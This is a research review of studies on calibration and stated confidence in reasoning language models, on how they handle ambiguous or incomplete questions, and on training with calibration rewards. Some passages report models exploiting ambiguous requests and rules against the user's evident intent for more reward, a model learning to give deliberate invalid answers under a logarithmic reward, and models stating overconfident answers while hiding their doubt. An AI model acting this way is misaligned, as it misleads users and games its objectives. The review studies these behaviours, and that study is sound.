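| Trace | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the review of confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
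| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same happened on NonambigQA. So the hedges mostly lowered the model's stated confidence overall, and they don't seem to have helped it identify which answers were wrong.

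Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%. But merging levels creates ties, which would normally lower AUROC if the higher levels were already more accurate. GPT-4.1, which may be able to answer many of the questions itself, may also have made correct traces sound more convincing when it rewrote them.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also links models' confidence to whether the trace contains confidence-related phrases. Changes in trace length did not consistently explain the effect.

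Removing alternatives and backtracking from the trace harmed calibration the most. This supports the idea that considering other answers helps a model judge its own. But the edited trace contains only arguments for the model's answer, and reading those alone might make the model more confident.

Non-reasoning models could gain the same benefit without extra training. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces in the prompt as examples. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of GLM-4, a non-reasoning 32-billion-parameter model, from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. Copying a way of working can evidently improve a model's calibration, so a hesitant style may be useful even if the model learned it by imitation.

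### Can a model state its confidence without working it out?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a model can report its confidence directly or has to explore possible answers first. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions from five datasets, covering factual recall and maths. They controlled how much the model wrote before answering by cutting its reasoning trace off early, or by adding "Wait" and making it continue.

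Without reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning it rose to 0.80, and the best result was 0.88. Average confidence in correct answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%. This gap helps to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but 80% is still far too high for wrong answers.

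Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, but that wasn't the only cause of the improvement. On the recall questions, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 220 tokens of reasoning, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten short answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. This took about as many tokens as the 220-token traces. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.72 for stated confidence. On recall questions the gap was much smaller, at 0.89 against 0.84.

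They also gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and used its uncertainty about the final answer as a confidence score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence. The traces therefore contained enough information for another model to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as the original model did.

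Podolak and Verma's results don't quite establish their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of confidence that it can report directly. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the reader and the model often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The model's AUROC without reasoning was also above chance on recall questions, and Yoon and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.689 for the same model on TriviaQA. A more cautious conclusion is that the model can give a somewhat informative confidence score immediately, and a much more informative one after it has explored the alternatives in writing.

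### More thinking by the same model

To test whether more reasoning further improves calibration, Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, settings that control how much a model writes before answering. Averaged over all the benchmarks, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper emphasises growing overconfidence.

The benefit depended on whether thinking improved the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased by much more. Thinking longer often lets a model solve a science problem but can't supply an obscure date that it never learned.

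Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

In the published version of the study, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that on hard problems, longer reasoning concentrates the model's probability on its most likely line of thought. They did not test this directly, but *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. As a trace converges on an answer, that answer becomes easier to predict from the text before it, so confidence rises whether or not the answer is right. This study measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, so the result may not carry over fully to stated confidence.

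Longer traces nevertheless tend to come with lower confidence, both in that study and in the work of Zeng and colleagues, because models write more about hard questions and are less confident about them. Making a model write more about the same question can still increase its confidence.

Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they added "Wait" to finished traces. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Results were more favourable for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues ran at three levels of effort in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). Most of the benefit seems to come from doing some reasoning, and extending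 it seems to add much less.

How the model uses the extra text may matter more than its length. Mei and colleagues gave finished traces to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws. In one example, a model had guessed with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. On review, the model wrote that it had relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened average ECE.

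### Results from 2026

Stated confidence remained unreliable in tests of open models. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 traces from six models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions that included medicine, law and finance. Yoon and colleagues' method had an average ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. The best-calibrated alternative was a small model trained to predict from the text of a trace whether the answer was correct. It had an ECE of 0.148 and an AUROC of 0.670.

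That comparison favours the alternative because it learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the reasoning models had no training in stating confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000, so some models may have been cut off before they finished reasoning.

Del and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in three open reasoning models, with average AUROCs of 0.713 in maths, 0.738 in other technical subjects and 0.685 in the humanities. Law was much worse, at 0.574. Asking each question twice and averaging stated confidence with the agreement between answers raised the three averages to 0.842, 0.802 and 0.749. The second attempt evidently adds information that a single trace and its stated confidence miss.

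The strongest closed models did considerably better on ConfidenceBench, which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, which scored 0.367.

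These scores depend partly on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score shows that its confidence distinguished between answers. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Stating 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, so this person seems to have been considerably better than Gemini at recognising doubtful answers, though one volunteer is a very small sample.

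Some errors also went in the opposite direction from those of 2025. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question. On the supposedly unknowable facts, the better models often stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models it tested. In one case it describes, Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, more than twice GPT-5.2's. The paper argues that models probably need separate training for calibration. Other researchers have tried this by rewarding accurate confidence.

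Recent models differed widely in calibration in a small audit by Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, which asked them to read values from charts and state their confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time but stated 89.3% confidence on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time and stated 97.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked almost perfectly calibrated, with 97.1% accuracy and 97.9% confidence. On 41 harder questions about financial documents, its accuracy was 82.9% when it had only the relevant files and 78.9% when they were mixed with irrelevant ones, so the same confidence would have been 15 to 19 points too high.

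## What do reasoning models do with ambiguous or incomplete questions?

Most calibration tests use questions with one correct answer. When a question has two readings, or leaves out a fact the answer depends on, models without special training for such cases usually pick an answer anyway and rarely tell the user what they assumed. Their traces often contain much more doubt than their answers.

### "Some" with and without thinking

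If someone says "Some students passed", most listeners conclude that not all of them did. Strictly speaking, the sentence would also be true if every student had passed. Linguists call "some, but not all" the pragmatic reading and "at least some" the literal one. "Or" has a similar pair of readings, since "tea or coffee" usually suggests only one of the two but doesn't logically rule out both.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how thinking affects the choice between these readings. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how much it wrote before answering, comparing answers given without thinking to answers given after a full trace of up to 8,192 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this design because their thinking can be switched off.

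In a typical question, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one.

Two theories of how people understand language predict opposite effects of more thinking. In one, working out what a speaker means takes effort, so more thinking should produce more pragmatic answers. In the other, listeners take "some" to mean "some but not all" by default and cancel the "not all" if they stop to check what the words strictly require, so more thinking should produce more literal answers.

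The results for "some" and "or" mostly fit the second theory. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers by 28.2 percentage points on "some" and by 36.4 points on "or". The rates without thinking were only 29.5% and 37.4%, so thinking almost eliminated the pragmatic reading. Qwen3-32B's rates started higher and fell by 51.3 points on "some" and 46.5 points on "or".

Of the 40 open models that Kou and colleagues tested, 30 became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both. Four became more pragmatic, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when the options were "yes" and "no". OpenAI's GPT-5 also became more literal, by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or", when its reasoning effort went from minimal to high.

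DeepSeek-V4 is an exception. Thinking raised the rate of pragmatic answers on "some" by 8.9 points in V4-Pro and 16.9 points in V4-Flash, but did not significantly change the rate on "or".

However, the researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 only with yes/no questions, on which a model can seem more pragmatic just by saying "yes" more often. Magistral-Small, another apparent exception, did that. When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking lowered Magistral-Small's rate of pragmatic answers by 52.9 points. DeepSeek-V4's result could have the same cause.

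On the reworded question, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers by 22.7 points, so some of the drop on the original question may come from a tendency to say "no".

A third version avoided "yes" and "no" by asking whether the second statement must be true, may be true or must be false. Thinking still lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers, by 34.0 points on "some" and 13.8 on "or", and 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the words. But this wording may itself encourage a literal reading once a model starts to reason, because asking what follows from a sentence sounds more like a logic exercise than asking what a speaker believes.

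With thinking, Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate at interpreting indirect answers, such as when a person asked if they want a new challenge says they have been bored at work. It also improved by 10.7 points on figurative language, so thinking didn't make the models worse at understanding speakers in general.

The sentence allows both readings, so the literal one isn't a mistake in itself. A model that considered both would use the context to choose between them. For example, "some tests failed" strongly suggests that others passed if the speaker has checked every result, but not if the speaker has seen only a few.

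Kou and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in what the speaker knew. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers differed by only 4.2 points between the paired scenarios. The gap was far larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it shrank from 84.0 points at low reasoning effort to 62.5 at high effort.

### Forcing an answer from an unfinished trace

To find where the model's reading of the question changes, Kou and colleagues cut each trace off at several points and made the model answer immediately. Scalena and colleagues used a similar method to find where the final answer becomes fixed.

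With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer to 35.8% of the questions about "some". This rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of its trace and fell to 1.1% by the end. The researchers describe this as entertaining the pragmatic reading and then cancelling it. In 67.4% of traces, the final answer was literal, but cutting the trace off early produced a pragmatic answer at one or more points.

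A separate experiment found a larger early rise in pragmatic answers. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a budget of 128 thinking tokens, followed by a sentence about limited time, instead of cutting finished traces. On a smaller set of questions, the model gave the pragmatic answer 66.7% of the time, 37.2 percentage points more than without thinking. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the rate was 21.8 points lower than without thinking.

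The early rise doesn't occur in every model. Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers was already 17.2 points lower after 128 tokens and 56.7 points lower by the end.

A forced answer shows what the model would say if its reasoning stopped at that point, so the fall from 52.0% to 1.1% is good evidence that the later part of the trace affects the answer. The fall doesn't show that the model was weighing two readings after 128 tokens, and Kou and colleagues say that the method does not reveal a hidden interpretation.

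The same pattern could have several other explanations. An early pragmatic answer may be the model's quick first response, given before it has compared any readings. A rate of 52% could mean that the model is undecided on every question, or that it firmly prefers one reading on about half of them and the other reading on the rest. The 67.4% figure counts a trace even if only one of up to eight cuts gives a pragmatic answer. The question also spells out the "not all" statement, so the model doesn't have to think of that reading itself.

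A trace can also contain a possibility that the forced answer leaves out. In one published example, the model is asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace states that the sentence is true, raises doubt about whether it is a good description, and settles on "yes". When the trace is cut off right after "But wait, maybe the answer is No", the forced answer is still "yes".

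Terms such as "technically" did not reliably signal a switch to the literal reading. Kou and colleagues had predicted that these terms would come just before the switch, but this happened in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that switched, and the terms were just as common in traces that didn't.

The opening of a trace did affect the models' answers. When the researchers started Qwen3-32B's traces with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its rate of pragmatic answers on "some" rose from 15.4% to 29.5%. A neutral sentence of the same length lowered it to 10.3%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intent raised the rate from 1.3% to 44.9%, while the neutral one raised it to 11.5%.

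### When the literal default appears in training

Kou and colleagues expected that models read questions literally because of RL that rewards only correctness. To test this, they measured which reading saved versions of several models, from different stages of training, preferred when they did not think first.

| Model family | Stage | Pragmatic reading of "some" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Base model | 75.6% |
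| OLMo-3 | After fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3 | After preference tuning | 53.8% |
| OLMo-3 | After the final RL stage | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3, separate branch | Base model followed directly by RL on maths | 78.2% |
| Tülu-3 | After fine-tuning | 46.2% |
| Tülu-3 | After preference tuning | 14.1% |
| Tülu-3 | After correctness-only RL | 14.1% |

OLMo-3 first showed the tendency to interpret questions literally by default when it learned to imitate reasoning traces. In Tülu-3, the tendency appeared during preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning on maths alone didn't produce it.

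RL may still contribute, since OLMo-3's rate fell by more than 20 points between preference tuning and the end of RL. Imitating traces doesn't always make a model literal. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose the pragmatic reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. The effect seems to depend on the whole training recipe, and comparing saved versions can't show which part is responsible.

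### Finding a second reading when it pays

Models can find a less obvious reading when it serves a goal they have been given. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It had not misunderstood the request, because in a separate multiple-choice test it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

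Another test used a card game with an ambiguous rule. A card scores 10 points if it is shaped like a diamond and its background is white or it shows the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a heart-shaped card with a black background and an H. It first calculated 10 points, because the H seemed enough. Then it noted that it was supposed to get as many points as possible, wrote out both ways of grouping the conditions, and chose the one that gave it 90.

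Choi and colleagues also swapped the payoffs, so that a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would score, on average, halfway between the best and worst results. Claude scored higher than that but fell well short of always choosing the more profitable reading.

Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly didn't exploit the loopholes, although the larger ones identified what the user wanted. This test can't show whether they identified the second reading, because a model that identifies both readings and does what the user meant behaves just like one that identifies only the obvious reading.

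### Maths problems with a missing number

Huang and colleagues argue that incomplete questions are harder to recognise than ambiguous ones. The wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, while an incomplete request may give no sign that anything is missing. Missing information should be easier to notice in maths problems, because the lack of a number interferes with the calculation.

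In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school-level word problems in the GSM8K dataset. They compared how models responded to the incomplete problems and to the originals. They counted a response as an abstention if it identified the missing information and either declined to answer or requested that information.

| Model | Tokens per response, complete | Tokens per response, incomplete | Abstained on incomplete problems |
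|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The first two models don't write long reasoning traces, and they abstained more often than most of the reasoning models. The exception was o1, which abstained most often of all the models on these problems.

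The reasoning models' traces usually expressed doubt early that the problem could be solved. Fan and colleagues divided the traces into steps at paragraph breaks and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed such doubt. For DeepSeek-R1, 95.5% of the traces did, with the first doubt appearing at the second step on average. The traces had about 54 steps, so nearly all of the reasoning came after that point. Across four reasoning models, and including tests on formulas with undefined variables, 83% to 100% of traces expressed doubt, on average within the first four steps.

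After that, the models reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant, tried out assumptions and doubted the results. The traces therefore contained far more hedges than those for complete problems. Dividing Fan and colleagues' word counts for DeepSeek-R1 by its average response length gives these approximate rates:

| Words | Count, complete | Count, incomplete | Per 1,000 tokens, complete | Per 1,000 tokens, incomplete |
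|---|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| "alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| "wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| "check" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Longer traces don't explain the whole increase. "Perhaps", "maybe" and "might" became about four times as frequent per token, and so did "alternatively". "Wait" rose much less and "check" became rarer, which suggests that the hedging words and "alternatively" are better indicators of missing information. The comparison uses matched versions of the same problems, so it is fairly strong evidence that some hedging depends on the question and is not only a habit of style.

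Fine-tuning on another model's responses can still spread the behaviour. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Its responses to GSM8K problems became much longer, especially when a number was missing, and it abstained less often. It had evidently learned from the examples to keep working on a problem it couldn't solve.

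*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on questions that also covered history, science and medicine. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces explicitly recognised that information was missing or ambiguous for 45.3% of incomplete questions, but the model abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%.

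These detection rates are much lower than Fan and colleagues' suspicion rates. The questions were different, and a remark such as "perhaps this can't be solved" may count as suspicion but not as explicit recognition. The models still answered most of the questions they had recognised as incomplete.

Gu and colleagues closed much of the gap without any training by telling the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, and to say so if they didn't. The abstention rates rose to 52.7% and 65.8%, while accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points. The default behaviour therefore seems to reflect a strong tendency to answer more than an inability to notice that information is missing.

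Measurements inside the models support this. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect missing information in maths problems. In six open models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.97 on a dataset they weren't trained on. But using a probe to decide when to ask for clarification didn't reliably improve final results, mainly because the models made poor use of the clarifications they received.

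### Guesses that don't look like guesses

When a factual question lacks information, a model can fill the gap with a plausible guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 142 factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same.

Five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. If a question was meant to be about a particular chief, for example, an answer about a different chief counted as wrong even if it was true of that chief.

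A hedge appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that context was missing.

Models hedged somewhat more often when the question was incomplete. A hedge appeared in 16.4% of correct answers to incomplete questions and 8.2% of correct answers to complete ones. With wrong answers included, the shares were roughly 22% and 14%. These figures leave out the cases in which a model asked for clarification, which may be the ones in which it was most uncertain.

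The wording would do little to help a user spot errors, though. Across both versions, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, but hedges were so rare that three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures describe final answers, not reasoning traces, because Sadi and colleagues turned thinking off or set it to the lowest available level. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged qualifications. The two raters' agreement on hedges had a kappa of only 0.498 at first, and reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

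More reasoning doesn't necessarily help models handle incomplete questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers, on requests that lacked important details. A judge model looked for signs in the agents' reasoning and final answers that they had noticed the missing details, and most often found none. When the agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking the user. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, but it didn't reliably improve the answer.

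### Predicting how people will disagree

Ambiguity can also show up as disagreement between people. If three out of five people label a post as hateful, a model that accounts for the range of interpretations should predict a split of about 60 to 40.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 setups on three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The setups combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a prediction. Asking a model to state the percentage worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them, so the main comparisons use stated percentages.

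Ni and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a label. If the model predicts 90% and the true share is 60%, the distance is 0.3. They also measured the correlation between predicted and actual variance, which is p(1 − p) for a share p. Variance is highest at an even split, so this correlation measures how well the model predicts which items people disagree about.

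On items that divided people, the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models made the closer prediction in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On randomly chosen items, most of which caused less disagreement, the reasoning models were closer to the true share in 62% of comparisons but had the better variance correlation in only 40%.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions on divisive items in 70% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer didn't reliably help.

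Ni and colleagues also read responses to 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people with different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with a single correct answer teaches a model to look for one correct interpretation, but 40 items are too few to establish it.

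The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RL. Only the largest reasoning model, R1, went through RL for reasoning, and the weaker predictions of the four smaller ones may come from imitating R1's traces.

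## What happens when training rewards calibrated confidence?

Several research groups have trained models with rewards for expressing uncertainty. In small open models, this has often sharply reduced overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. However, the improvement is mainly in the numerical confidence a model gives for its answer, and these rewards don't encourage a model to state which readings of a question it considered.

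### Why correctness-only RL favours guessing

Under correctness-only RL, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model that writes "100%" next to every guess gets the same reward as one that gives the same answers but states its actual confidence.

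Damani and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. The model's average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, rose with training from about 93% to almost 100%. Its AUROC after training was 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Isha Puri, one of the paper's lead authors, said in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) that ordinary RL "actively hurts" calibration. Her claim held on tasks outside the training data, where average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. But on HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and confidence had little room to rise.

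### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q after its answer, and the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness, and the second is the squared error from the Brier score. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

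Subtracting the expected squared error, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), from p gives the expected reward:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best when q = p, because any other value makes the last term larger. Honest confidence then earns p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results as a theorem. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the rewards are:

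| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same reward from a different starting point. In its setup, each of many users accepts an answer only if the stated confidence reaches a personal threshold t. A user who accepts gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong, and a user who rejects gets zero. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is half the RLCR reward. A model that maximises this reward therefore serves cautious and bold users equally well.

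RLCR gives a weaker incentive than correctness-only RL to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness-only RL but 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

Scores that favour stating the true probability, as the Brier score does, are called proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is another. It would replace the squared error with a penalty of −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest confidence would then have an expected reward of

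p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. The model would therefore do better to give a wrong answer on purpose whenever its best attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough to make the likelier answer score higher. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no finite reward for correctness would remove the problem, though a larger reward would shrink the range in which deliberate errors score higher.

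Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it learned to do this almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

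The failure is less likely when a model can often find the right answer. On HotpotQA, training with the logarithmic score gave an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. These results were slightly worse than RLCR's, but the model did not collapse. Dropping the reward for correctness did much more damage. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

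### Training with missing evidence

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues gave the model 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. One third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, one third with only one, and one third with neither. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The table compares RLCR with the base model, correctness-only RL, and a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The other tasks are six sets of factual, scientific, mathematical and common-sense questions.

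| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

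These HotpotQA scores come from 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present. On another 500 questions with evidence missing, as in training, RLCR had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.54 for correctness-only RL. RLCR's AUROC was higher on these questions, at 0.80, probably because a missing paragraph is a clue that the answer may be wrong.

One of these questions was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The correctness-only model answered "American". The RLCR model wrote that he had appeared in French and Italian films, answered "French" and gave a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and scoring required an exact match, so this sensible answer counted as wrong. RLCR trains a model to predict whether its answer will match the reference, so its confidence should also reflect uncertainty about how the reference is worded.

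ECE averaged 0.21 on other tasks but varied widely. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the RLCR model was right only 12.1% of the time and still too confident. On CommonsenseQA the model was right 91.3% of the time, so its ECE of 0.30 must come from too little confidence. Correctness-only RL had an ECE of 0.09 there, because near-total confidence is close to calibrated when most answers are right. The RLCR model seems to have carried over a moderate level of doubt without adjusting it enough to each task's difficulty.

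It still ranked answers better than the correctness-only model on all six tasks, although its AUROC on GPQA's science questions was only 0.55.

In a separate experiment on 15,000 maths problems, RLCR lowered ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10 compared with correctness-only RL, with almost the same accuracy. On other tasks it lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25. The model's analyses were generic and rarely referred to specific steps of the solution. Fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before RL made its own analyses more specific and raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78.

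That extra stage also cut accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### How much does the written analysis matter?

RLCR changes the reward and also makes the model write about its uncertainty. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues ran the HotpotQA-trained models with and without the written analysis:

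| Model | Written analysis | HotpotQA ECE | Tokens per response | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 249 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 113 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only RL | Yes | 0.34 | 224 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only RL | No | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When the models don't analyze their uncertainty, switching from correctness-only RL to RLCR, which also rewards calibration, lowers expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.28. Asking the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty lowers ECE by only 0.03, so a model can write at length about what might be wrong and still report far too much confidence.

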